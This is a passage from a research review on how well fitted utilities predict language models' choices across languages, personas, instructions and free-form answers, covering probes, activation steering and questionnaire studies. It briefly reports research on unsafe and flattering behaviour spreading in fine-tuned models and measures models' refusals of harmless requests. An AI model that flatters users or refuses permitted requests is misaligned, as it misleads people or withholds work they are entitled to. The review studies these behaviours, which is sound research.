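*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that language models used to grade texts gave individual answers substantially different scores in different languages. Their pairwise accuracy, meaning how often they scored the better of two answers at least as high as the worse one, stayed about the same. For each of eight graders, it varied by no more than 8 percentage points between English, Russian, Italian and German, on both chat and safety questions. As with Lin's depression ratings, a fixed cut-off could still lead to different decisions in different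 languages.

In GYROval, the model's role affected scores much more than language did. Across all models, 57% of answers favoured the emancipative or secular option when the model acted as an agent, compared with 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour. Each role has its own scenarios, which may explain some of this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales, so its position was easy to predict. T-Lite, a smaller model, ranged from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale. Even when a model's rank is stable, a researcher couldn't use the rank alone to predict how often the model would choose the emancipative option as an agent.

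In forced choices, a shift in utility common to all items cancels out. The problem arises when a shift affects some items but not their alternatives. Suppose a model chooses between keeping a sum of money and making one of five charitable donations. In English, the donations have utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and keeping the money has a utility of 2.5. In Korean, the utility of each donation is 1 lower, but the utility of keeping the money is still 2.5.

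The donations rank in the same order in both languages, and the utilities of all six items correlate at 0.96. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the language model chooses the middle donation over the money falls from 62% to 38%. A researcher who relied on the English ranking would wrongly predict which of those two options the language model usually chooses in the other language.

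A factor model could represent this change well, because one factor that separates donations from money would account for all five shifts. The donations all have the same score on that factor, so estimating the Korean loading on it would require calibration choices between a donation and the money.

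## Prediction across personas and instructions

Paraphrasing or translating a prompt should not change a model's preferences, so a change in its choices points to a problem with the wording or the measurement. Personas and instructions are harder to judge because they may be intended to change the preferences. If a researcher tells a model that it loves cheese and it starts to pick tasks about cheese, a forecast based on its earlier choices will fail even if the researcher measured its earlier preferences perfectly.

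A forecast can also fail because the model doesn't take on the role. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, to play a man who enjoys cruelty and say what makes a meaningful life. The model refused the role and replied that it was a harmless assistant. In other cases, a model follows an instruction only partly or takes it too far.

Two simple forecasts help distinguish these outcomes. One repeats the default preferences, as if the instruction changed nothing. The other gives the choices expected if the model follows the instruction exactly. A factor model has to predict choices more accurately than both, which it can do only if models depart from these forecasts in ways that recur across personas.

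### Preferences that persist

A model's default preferences predict its answers surprisingly well when its persona is built from demographic facts. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each model rated statements about values and morality on a six-point scale as each of 200 random characters, assembled from attributes such as age, religion, occupation and country. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option. The models also ranked the values in almost the same order with and without personas, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

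That comparison averages over all the characters, so opposite shifts can cancel out. In a separate analysis of three models, the average rating for tradition ranged from 2.48 for non-religious characters to 4.32 for Orthodox ones. A single default rating would therefore differ from the average for at least one of these groups by 0.92 points or more.

Answers about harm and fairness changed least. Around 90% of them fell on two neighbouring options, compared with 62% to 68% for loyalty, authority and purity. Lee and colleagues call this inertia and think it probably comes from training. The similar answers may also be a sensible portrayal of the personas, since someone's age or occupation gives little reason to expect unusual views on hurting a defenceless animal. The order of the items also affected the results. When they randomised it, the score for harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14, and the scores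 for the five moral values correlated at 0.77 with the original ones.

*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that models behaved more consistently on attributes that a persona defines than on those it leaves open. On open attributes, models often followed stereotypes, such as scoring higher on extroversion when playing "happy" characters. Where no stereotype applied, they often returned to a default character. A reasonable starting point for a withheld persona is therefore to predict default preferences for every item that its description doesn't bear on, either directly or through a stereotype.

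Even a detailed character may leave most of a model's decisions unchanged. In the simulated stories of *ANIMASK* (2026), the persona and the underlying model favored different actions at about one decision in four. At those decisions, five models chose the persona's action 54% to 68% of the time, and Gemini chose it 36% of the time. The persona therefore changed about one decision in six or seven overall, or one in eleven for Gemini. These figures exclude the 17% to 34% of characters, depending on the model, that failed a check for the presence of the persona, so the influence across all characters is probably smaller.

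An instruction's effect can also depend on the model's initial preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained small models to favour either logic or feeling and then gave them the opposite instruction. In one task, the model chose between machines with uncertain rewards. Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine with fewer past observations in 74.3% of cases before training, and in 31.3% after training to favour feeling. An instruction to be logical raised the original model's rate by only 4.3 points, to 78.6%, but it raised the retrained model's rate by 35 points, to 66.3%. Adding the instruction's effect on the original model to the retrained model's rate would have given a prediction of about 36%.

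Without the instruction, the retrained model was 43 points below the original. When both models received the instruction, the gap was 12 points, so most of the trained difference had disappeared, though Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasise that the trained tendency still persists.

### A predictor trained on the default assistant

Gilg and colleagues tested prediction across much more varied personas. They collected 6,000 tasks from real chats, standard instruction sets, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had each model choose one to complete. They then fitted a Thurstone utility for each task from these choices.

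They then trained a linear predictor, known as a probe, to estimate a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of the task prompt. They fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks under the default assistant, used 1,000 more to set the penalty on large weights, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. Its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they withheld each of 14 topics in turn, the correlations fell to 0.834 and 0.872. A predictor that used only a numerical summary of the task text did worse, especially on withheld topics.

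All of this concerns new items in a familiar context. To test new contexts, they gave Gemma one-paragraph persona prompts. They measured its utilities for 500 tasks under 15 personas and the default assistant, then chose six dissimilar personas to use alongside the default: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and the evil character. No two of these seven had utilities correlated above 0.51, so one persona's ranking would be a poor guide to another's choices.

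The 16 sets of utilities from the first step also roughly indicate how many factors it takes to describe such personas. The two strongest patterns account for 52% of the variance, and the rest comes from further factors, quirks of single personas and noise. The 52% figure comes from all 16 sets, so it doesn't show how well two factors would predict a seventeenth.

In the main test, Gilg and colleagues applied the predictor trained on the assistant to the other six personas. Their baseline was the correlation between the assistant's utilities and each persona's own. The predictor beat this baseline for all six. For the evil persona, it reached +0.243, compared with the baseline of −0.146 given earlier.

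Part of this advantage comes from the predictor's inputs. Its weights come from the assistant, but the activations come from Gemma processing each task with the evil prompt in place, so they can reflect how the character's description bears on the task. A forecast from the assistant's choices has no information about the persona. The predictor needs no choices by the evil persona, but using it requires running the model under that persona first.

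The baseline also can't reverse its sign, whereas a factor model with a negative loading could. If the assistant's utilities were reversed, they would score +0.146, which would cut the predictor's lead from 0.389 to 0.097. Under the normality assumption used for the comparison between languages, the predictor would order about 58% of task pairs correctly and the reversed baseline about 55%, so neither forecasts well. Because the relationship is so weak, a researcher would need a few hundred calibration choices to be confident that the sign is negative.

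Even the sign of the predictor's own score may depend on the experimental setup. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, trained a predictor on the default assistant and obtained a score of −0.16 for the same evil character. That report used a neighbouring layer of the network, the next position in the prompt and a different selection of tasks.

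In that report, Gemma also received prompts that stated a liking or a dislike, such as a passion for cheese. Its utilities under these prompts had a correlation of only 0.11 with its default utilities, so reversing the sign would not have helped the baseline. The predictor still reached 0.63, which shows that the activations contained information that the default choices lacked.

With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation for other personas from 0.49 to 0.71. This is close to the test a factor model requires, but the five personas included both a villain and the evil character, and a predictor trained on the villain alone had a correlation of 0.68 on the evil character. Withholding both from training would have been a harder test.

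Transfer is less certain when the character comes from training rather than a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor beat the baseline on all eleven trained characters that Gilg and colleagues tested, but they picked the best layer for each character, which biases the result upward. They also trained Qwen to be a sadist, and transfer between that character and the assistant was close to zero, at −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

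### Shared preferences or obedience

Some researchers think of all personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent resembled the assistant, the errors in predicting one persona from another should be biased towards the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested this on 30 ordered pairs of personas that excluded the assistant. After they controlled for the target persona's actual utilities, the predictions correlated on average at 0.672 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.293 with the assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's utilities, the remainder of the predictions resembled the mathematician persona's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

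The paper concludes that there is no clear persona-independent attractor. This is evidence against a hidden assistant underlying every persona in Gemma. An underlying agent could still exist if its preferences differ from the assistant's or if a linear predictor can't detect it. But a low-rank model doesn't require such an agent, because personas can share factors without any one persona being the original.

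Gilg and colleagues now word their main claim more cautiously. In a conference abstract, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but in the current version they claim only that some preference information transfers.

Gilg and colleagues argue that the predictor does not merely measure obedience, meaning how well a task fits the persona prompt. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which they altered Gemma's activations. They added the predictor's weights to the activations for one task and subtracted them from those for the other. Gemma then chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task's activations had the weights added. The same method made the evil persona choose harmless tasks, although it was prompted to find constructive tasks disgusting. If the weights represented obedience, adding them to either task's activations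 should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task.

They also report training the predictor without any persona prompt and finding that it tracks choices when instructions conflict. For example, a model told to love mathematics and hate cheese may be given a mathematics problem about cheese, and the prompt doesn't specify which preference should take priority.

These arguments make simple obedience an unlikely explanation for Gemma's behavior, but the authors acknowledge that they don't rule out every explanation based on following instructions. Altering Qwen's activations in the same way had almost no effect on its choices. The dispute matters less for forecasting, because an accurate measure of obedience would also predict many of a persona's choices.

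### Predicting the effect of an instruction

When an instruction states a preference in numbers, researchers can make an exact forecast by assuming that the model fully obeys it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made such forecasts for medical decisions. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases from four problems: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, a model stated the probability of the condition and, in a separate prompt, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

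Yamin and colleagues used these answers to infer the relative penalties that the model's decisions imply for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. Suppose missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is bad enough to rule out. A consistent model then diagnoses the disease whenever its probability exceeds 20%. A model that diagnoses only above 50% behaves as if the two errors were equally bad.

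They next told the models which costs to use. To forecast the effect, they kept each model's stated probabilities, replaced its inferred costs with the instructed ones, and calculated how much this would reduce the total cost of its decisions. Across all the combinations they tested, the forecast and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. The inferred costs help predict where an instruction will make a large difference, but a linear fit to the forecasts would explain only about 31% of the variation in the actual reductions. All the evidence comes from four model configurations and four medical problems, so the relationship may be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

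The forecast is wrong largely because models don't fully adopt the instructed costs. GPT-5 was the most likely to end up near the target with high reasoning, and the most likely to stop short with minimal reasoning. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. If these tendencies are stable, a researcher could estimate them from some instructions and use them to predict the response to others, which would be a proper test on withheld contexts.

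In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of the condition to the prompt. They forecast the effect by replacing the model's stated probabilities with the true ones and keeping its inferred costs, which assumed that its preferences would stay the same. The forecast's correlation with the actual effect was −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller real ones. Adding the true probability had also changed the models' apparent preferences. They became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Adding a model's own earlier estimate also made it more decisive, although this gave it no new information.

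The study also reports correlations of 0.91 for cost instructions and 0.75 for supplied probabilities. The researchers re-estimated the costs from decisions the models made after the new prompt, so these figures aren't forecasts. The correlations do suggest that a change in costs describes the new behaviour well, and that the difficulty lies in knowing the new costs in advance.

### Choosing on behalf of a user

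Information about a user can change a model's choices as much as a persona can. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose hotel rooms for someone else. Each of the 240 pairs of rooms could differ in price, view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone and cancellation terms. The researchers fitted a logit model, which works like Bradley–Terry but builds each room's utility from its features. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the language model's implied willingness to pay for that feature.

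The table shows this value for club access, in Hong Kong dollars.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Student on a tight budget | −190 | 160 | No estimate: always chose the cheaper room |
| Business traveller whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

Reusens and colleagues fitted a separate model for each prompt and held out no choices, so these figures don't test predictions of new choices. They still show how badly a forecast from the plain prompt could fail. Suppose two rooms differ only in club access and a price gap of HK$800. Based on the first row, GPT-4o would usually take the room with club access, but for the student it would usually take the cheaper one. The forecast would be wrong for the student because GPT-4o had sensibly adapted its choice to the user.

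Wording can shift the same estimate even when the user's needs haven't changed, which is a measurement problem. The prompt described the club at greater length than the other features, and shortening that description cut Llama's valuation from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

The most extreme values are hard to take literally. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the choices can't show that Gemini would pay HK$92,562 for club access. The estimate is divided by the weight on price, so it becomes very large when a model almost ignores price. The negative value for the student is also weakly supported, because Llama and GPT-4o both took the cheaper room in more than 95% of the student's pairs, which leaves little evidence about the other features.

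For the student, a researcher who read the persona prompt and predicted the cheaper room every time would have been right in over 95% of cases. Tests should include this kind of prediction as a baseline whenever a prompt describes what the character or user wants. The baseline would be hard to beat for the personas of Gilg and colleagues, whose prompts specify which tasks the character enjoys and hates.

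Examples of a user's past choices had less predictable effects. Three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6 to 10, and three of the user choosing the cheaper room lowered valuations overall. But a single clear example of a cheap choice raised most of GPT-4o's valuations. When the researchers combined the business traveller persona with three examples of expensive choices, Gemini's choices implied that it preferred higher prices.

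### Reusing what one persona prompt revealed

If a persona's effect were stable, researchers could measure it once and reuse it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* tests this for 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An attribute's effect is the change in the log-odds between two answers when only that attribute changes. The study uses a multiplier for each attribute and type of question to describe how training alters these effects. It estimates the multipliers on 181 questions and tests them on 45 new ones.

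When the wording of the persona prompt changed, newly estimated multipliers predicted the test answers better than reused ones in all six models, even when the reused ones could be rescaled by a common amount. The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that similarity came from their shared average. Without it, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did not make the reused multipliers' predictions worse.

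The effect of a trait measured alone is also a poor predictor of its effect in a full character profile. In the study, adding a single trait to a full profile, or changing one entry in it, had only 2% to 10% of the effect measured in isolation. A forecast that added up the separately measured effects would therefore have overstated each one at least tenfold. These figures come from base models, which have had no training as assistants, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation.

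Another approach is to keep the instruction and change the situation. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 24 sets of priorities concerning their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games about public goods, shared risks and a common resource. The weight on inequality can be positive or negative, so the method can represent a character who wants a larger gap between players. The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions, with differences between models and games. Weights and decision habits fitted in one game also had some predictive value in the others. This is encouraging for predicting choices in new situations under a familiar instruction, but it doesn't test whether results from 23 sets of priorities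 would predict behaviour under the 24th.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) withholds whole models, but it predicts how often they behave in a certain way, not what they prefer. It studies how far unsafe or flattering behaviour spreads to other domains in models fine-tuned to show it. A line fitted to the other models predicts a withheld model's rate in one domain from its rate in another. For unsafe responses, the median R² over 50 tests was 0.67, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. In seven tests, the forecasts were worse than using the withheld model's own average. Withholding whole model families raised the typical error only to about 11 points. Every forecast uses a rate measured in the withheld model, and that rate serves the same purpose as calibration choices.

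## From forced choices to free-form answers

A predictor that works for every persona and wording still predicts only which of two given items a model will pick, but people mostly ask language models open questions and get text back. To forecast that text from fitted utilities, a researcher needs a list of possible answers, a way to decide which answer the text expresses, and a formula that turns utilities into probabilities. A mistake in any of these can make the utilities seem much more or less predictive than they are.

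### Building the forecast

Suppose a researcher has fitted a model's utilities for five hobbies and then asks the model which hobby it would take up. If the model answers "beekeeping", which isn't on the list, the researcher can drop the answer or count it as a miss. Dropping such answers can make a poor predictor look accurate. If 70 of 100 answers are off the list and the predictor gets 24 of the other 30 right, its accuracy is 80%, although it predicted only 24 of the 100 answers. Counting them as misses can make accurate utilities fail the test only because the researcher didn't measure beekeeping.

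Having a model write the list fills the gaps, but the order in which it writes the options may be related to its later choices. Blumer and colleagues took their invented city names from a list of 200 that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written. The names often came in runs, such as several based on seasons followed by several based on compass directions. When Gemini models later chose between cities from different runs, they picked the one from the earlier run less than 44% of the time. Within a run, Gemini 3 Flash picked the earlier name 56% of the time. A model answering an open question might name one of the first options it would have listed, even if it would have picked another in a direct comparison.

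An answer that names a hobby is easy to code, but an essay is much harder. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to measure caution by counting phrases that usually signal a refusal. Models that described themselves as more guarded used more of these phrases (a correlation of 0.39). But human readers rated the models that used them more as less guarded (−0.42), so Contreras did not interpret the count. A flawed measure like this can make a prediction appear to succeed, whereas random coding errors weaken a link that really exists.

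The formula matters because an open question usually has more than two possible answers. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to n items is

P(i) = e^θi / (e^θ1 + … + e^θn)

If one item's utility is 1 higher than that of each of nine others, the model should pick it over any one of them 73% of the time, but name it from all ten only 23% of the time. A researcher who expected 73% in open questions too would wrongly conclude that the utilities had failed to predict the model's answers. The formula also counts near-duplicates as separate options. If a car and a kayak have the same utility, each has a probability of 50%, but adding a second kayak in another colour lowers the car's probability to 33%.

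The scale of the utilities may also change. A model that reasons at length before answering might choose its favourite nearly every time. In the ten-item example, doubling all the differences would raise the favourite's probability from 23% to 45%. The researcher can estimate the scale from a few free-form answers, which then serve as calibration choices.

### Naming the highest-utility option

Mazeika and colleagues directly tested whether fitted utilities predict free-form answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire, and measured how often the model named the option with its highest fitted utility. This rate grew with model size and exceeded 60% for the largest models. They conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, even in unconstrained settings.

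They don't report the number of options or the number of questions, and the 60% score is hard to interpret without both. With two options, chance is 50%, so 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. With five options it is half of the way, and with twenty about 58%. The 95% margin of error would be about 21 percentage points with 20 questions and 10 points with 100.

Chance is also a weak baseline. A large model has probably learned which of the museum's paintings is most famous, and fame could determine both its forced choices and its open answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, so a model's answers might be predicted nearly as well by another model's utilities as by its own. Comparing the accuracy of these two predictions would show how much of the 60% reflects a particular model's preferences.

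On the other hand, 60% may be close to the best achievable score. If five options have utilities of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the formula gives the top one a probability of only 43%. A model that named it 60% of the time would be more decisive than its forced choices imply. Scoring only whether the model names the top option also treats its second choice and its last choice as equally wrong. Log loss over all the options would avoid this.

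In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to make forced choices between outcomes as a simulated assembly of US citizens would, then measured the free-form score again. The training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. The free-form score, the share of open questions on which the model named its highest-utility option, fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, but they describe it as mostly preserved.

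This design could provide stronger evidence than a comparison of existing preferences, because it can show whether the text changes to match the new utilities. But the overall score doesn't isolate that effect, because many options may have ranked first both before and after training, and the model could keep naming those without any change in its text. The questions whose top option changed are the informative ones. The fall of 6.6 points is also hard to interpret without the number of questions. If the two scores came from independent samples, distinguishing the fall from chance would take about 390 questions in each.

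### Rankings from long arguments

An answer of several paragraphs can express many preferences at once. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values implied by models' short and long answers. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families, each before and after alignment training.

For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is associated with values such as honesty and courage, and silence with privacy and independence. The researchers estimated the strength of 301 values with TrueSkill, a rating system for team games. Each value is a player, each action is a team, and the action the model chooses wins the match. Like a Thurstone model, TrueSkill gives each player an average and a spread.

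For the long answers, the model had to write exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflected its strongest values. GPT-4o then separated the arguments and assigned values to each one. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared in an answer, and its final score was the average over the answers that mentioned it.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, whatever the number of arguments, though alignment training improved the agreement modestly. Rankings from long answers also differed among themselves, which limits how well forced choices could predict all of them. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than either did with rankings from 5. Agreement was generally lower on 63 survey questions about topics such as crime and automation than on the dilemmas.

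Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Suppose a model mentions loyalty in only five answers, always in the first of ten arguments, and mentions honesty in 900 answers, on average in the third. Loyalty would score −0.1 and honesty −0.3, so loyalty would rank higher even though the model rarely mentions it. GPT-4o also had to choose five values for every argument, even if only one or two fitted well. Both problems would lower the correlation with the short answers.

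Nair and Wang partly checked for noise by having each model write ten long answers to the same question. OLMo-7B's rankings varied a lot between repeats, which may explain why they were only weakly related to its short answers. But this check can't detect a mistake that GPT-4o makes every time.

The long answers did contain some information about the forced choices. The values that a model favoured in its forced choices tended to have more varied arguments in its long answers and, in most models, less specific ones. Part of the link with variety probably arises because favoured values come up in more situations. One Qwen model ranked respect and trust well above avoiding conflict, and when it argued for avoiding conflict, it added that doing so might erode respect and trust. The position of the argument doesn't capture that qualification, so a weak correlation between position and the forced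 choices doesn't show that the text is unrelated to them.

### When a model may decline to choose

In free text, a model can answer that it depends. Mahajan and colleagues allowed such answers but still had models choose from listed options. For each model, they ranked 16 values twice, once from its abstract comparisons and once from its choices between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice in a dilemma counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. They then correlated the two rankings.

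When both parts were forced choices, the correlations varied widely between models. Allowing neutral answers only on the abstract questions raised the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. With only 16 values, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the exact increase is uncertain. But the correlation rose for many models. It was also higher in more capable models under this protocol, but not when both parts were forced choices.

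When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. This protocol is the closest of the three to free text. The correlation could have fallen even if the preferences stayed the same, because the researchers discarded all neutral answers. A model that stays neutral in 95% of the dilemmas leaves only 150 choices to rank 16 values, and those choices may come from unusually one-sided dilemmas.

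A forecast of free-form answers should therefore predict how often the model will decline to choose, as well as what it will choose otherwise. Fitted utilities might help if models decline more often when two options have similar utilities. But a model may also decline because of the topic or because the question leaves out relevant facts, and forced choices can't show which of these reasons applies.

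Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. This often made the agreement worse, including for every Claude model. Perhaps the ranking was too crude to guide choices in the dilemmas, or other influences on the models' choices outweighed the instruction.

Many tests of "revealed preferences" use no free text. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), a model first gives a yes-or-no answer to a general question and then picks A or B in specific situations. The rate at which models followed a principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some pairs of questions are about different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, but in the follow-up the model plays Peter and picks which of two women he likes. A model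 could describe most people accurately and still give Peter different tastes.

### Questionnaires and observed behaviour

These weak links have two main explanations. Forced choices may measure something other than what determines free text. Alternatively, unreliable coding or too few models may hide a real link. Questionnaire studies allow a better test of these explanations because some report how reliable their measures are. They mostly use ratings rather than forced choices, so their results apply only indirectly to fitted utilities.

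Contreras asked 25 models from 17 developers to answer 300 items, 30 times each. The items concerned behaviour typical of chatbots, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and Contreras identified five traits from the answers. The models then answered 20 open prompts five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

The models' self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at just 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The human raters agreed much better with the language models that served as judges, at 0.51.

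We can apply Spearman's correction to the upper end of each interval to see whether unreliable ratings could make a strong link look weak. Only the human ratings need this correction, because the self-ratings were highly reliable.

| Trait | Correlation with human ratings | Upper end of 95% interval | Reliability of human ratings | Upper end after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
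| Deference | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.31 | Above 1 |

A strong link looks unlikely for guardedness, even after the correction, but the data can't rule one out for responsiveness, boldness or verbosity. The average over all five traits is more informative. Its upper end rises from 0.18 to about 0.3 after correction, so self-ratings are unlikely to predict most of these traits well. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because models from the same developer aren't independent and the reliabilities are estimates. Contreras calculates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40, the value for verbosity, with 80% power.

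Results are similar for measures that need no raters. Self-rated verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, which can be counted exactly. Word count is an imperfect measure of the trait, which is mostly about disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers. For unrequested offers, the correlation was 0.35.

The choice of coder can also make a prediction appear to succeed. Self-rated responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. Adjusting for length and formatting didn't remove the link with the language models' ratings. The evidence for a difference between the two correlations is a single test with p = 0.04, so the difference may be a fluke. Still, a researcher who used only language models as coders would have reported a good prediction that the human ratings hardly support.

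Like the GYROval rankings, these correlations compare models with each other, not items within one model. Suppose every model rates itself as concise and writes short answers. Each self-rating then predicts that model's behaviour well, but if the small differences between models are random, the correlation across models will be near zero. The low correlations are therefore evidence against using self-ratings to decide which of two models is more cautious, but weaker evidence on whether a model's utilities predict what it will write.

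### Comparisons within a model

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared rankings within each of eight open-weight models. The models completed two questionnaires about ten basic values and two about the Big Five personality traits. The researchers then took 104 real user queries, each with five prewritten replies, and calculated the probability that each model would generate each reply. Earlier human ratings had linked many of the replies to particular values or traits. A value's score was the average log-probability of the replies linked to it.

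The two value questionnaires ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, and the two personality questionnaires had a correlation of 0.77. The rankings from the reply probabilities had correlations of only 0.31 and 0.28 with the value questionnaires, and 0.26 and 0.11 with the personality ones. An average of 0.31 over eight models would be unusual if there were no link, so the value questionnaires probably carry some information. The personality correlations are too noisy to interpret because there are only five traits. For the longer personality questionnaire, they ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 across models.

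Fixed replies avoid the need to code free text, but the models didn't write them, so the test goes only part of the way from questionnaires to free-form answers. The scoring may also add noise. Long replies have lower probabilities than short ones whatever they express, although the gap between the two kinds of correlation remained when the researchers adjusted for length. Different values also appear in different queries, and some queries may have more predictable replies than others. Comparing each reply only with the other four for the same query would remove the effect of these differences in predictability.

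Their data are consistent with both explanations. Replies linked to the same value had probabilities no more alike than replies grouped at random. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistent questionnaire answers don't reflect a stable disposition. But the average of such dissimilar replies may also be an unreliable measure. If the reliability of the questionnaires is 0.74, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.31 when the reliability of the reply scores is about 0.36, which seems possible. Calculating the scores separately for two halves of the queries would show whether their reliability is that low.

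A check with human participants makes it less likely that the replies are the problem. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, including for people whose data the researchers had withheld, so people with different values do rate the replies differently. However, the participants rated the replies and didn't write any, so this check doesn't involve free text either.

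There is also direct evidence that questionnaires measure something else. Models could usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item was about, but they could rarely tell which one a reply was about. The researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. Answers to personality items on the same trait became much less consistent, and agreement with the reply probabilities increased. The models' consistency apparently came partly from recognising the topic. The items used to fit utilities, such as saving a child, are at least as transparent.

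Personas also affected the two measures differently. When a prompt gave a model an age, gender, education or political orientation, its answers to the longer value questionnaire usually shifted in the same direction as real differences between people, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity for the reply probabilities was −0.03. Loadings estimated from a persona's questionnaire answers may therefore be wrong for the text the persona writes.

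*Knowing But Not Doing* reports a similar gap without using free text. Ten models completed a questionnaire about the same ten values and chose among four possible actions in scenarios based on 3,000 Reddit posts. The correlation between the value rankings from the questionnaire and those from the chosen actions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 human participants.

Unreliable coding is an unlikely explanation here. Experts matched actions to the intended values with 91.3% accuracy, and the models' scenario choices barely changed between prompt wordings. The small number of values is a bigger problem, because a correlation of 0.32 over ten values has a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models hardly narrows the interval, because their scenario rankings correlated with each other at 0.99 to 1.00 and so provide little more information than one model's.

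The average human ranking in the scenarios also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average ranking. This suggests that the choices depended heavily on the options themselves. If the action written to express power was usually bad advice, nearly everyone would avoid it, however much they valued power. The scenario choices would then be weak evidence of anyone's values, and we would not expect a questionnaire to predict those choices well.

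### Separating the two explanations

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Low reliability can hide a link for verbosity, but it doesn't explain guardedness well, because people rated guardedness fairly consistently. Insensitive coders probably don't explain Zhou and Ackerman's null result either, because the same judges noticed the effect of direct instructions to try harder in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. But the claim that forced choices are unrelated to free text seems too strong, because the largest models name their highest-utility option 60% of the time, though a shared sense of what is famous or important could explain that figure.

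A better test would treat free text as another withheld context, using open questions with known sets of possible answers, including "no preference". It would use a few of the free-form answers as calibration choices and another model's utilities as a baseline. People would also code a sample of the answers to check for errors by an automatic coder. If the noise ceiling is high and the predictions still do no better than the baseline, the forced choices are measuring something other than what the free-form answers express. If the ceiling is low, the researcher needs more answers or a better coding method before concluding either way.

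## From forced choices to advice, refusals and effort

Outside forced choices, a model might recommend items with high fitted utilities, and it might work harder when one of those items is at stake. The evidence is strong for recommendations and much weaker for effort.

### Donation advice

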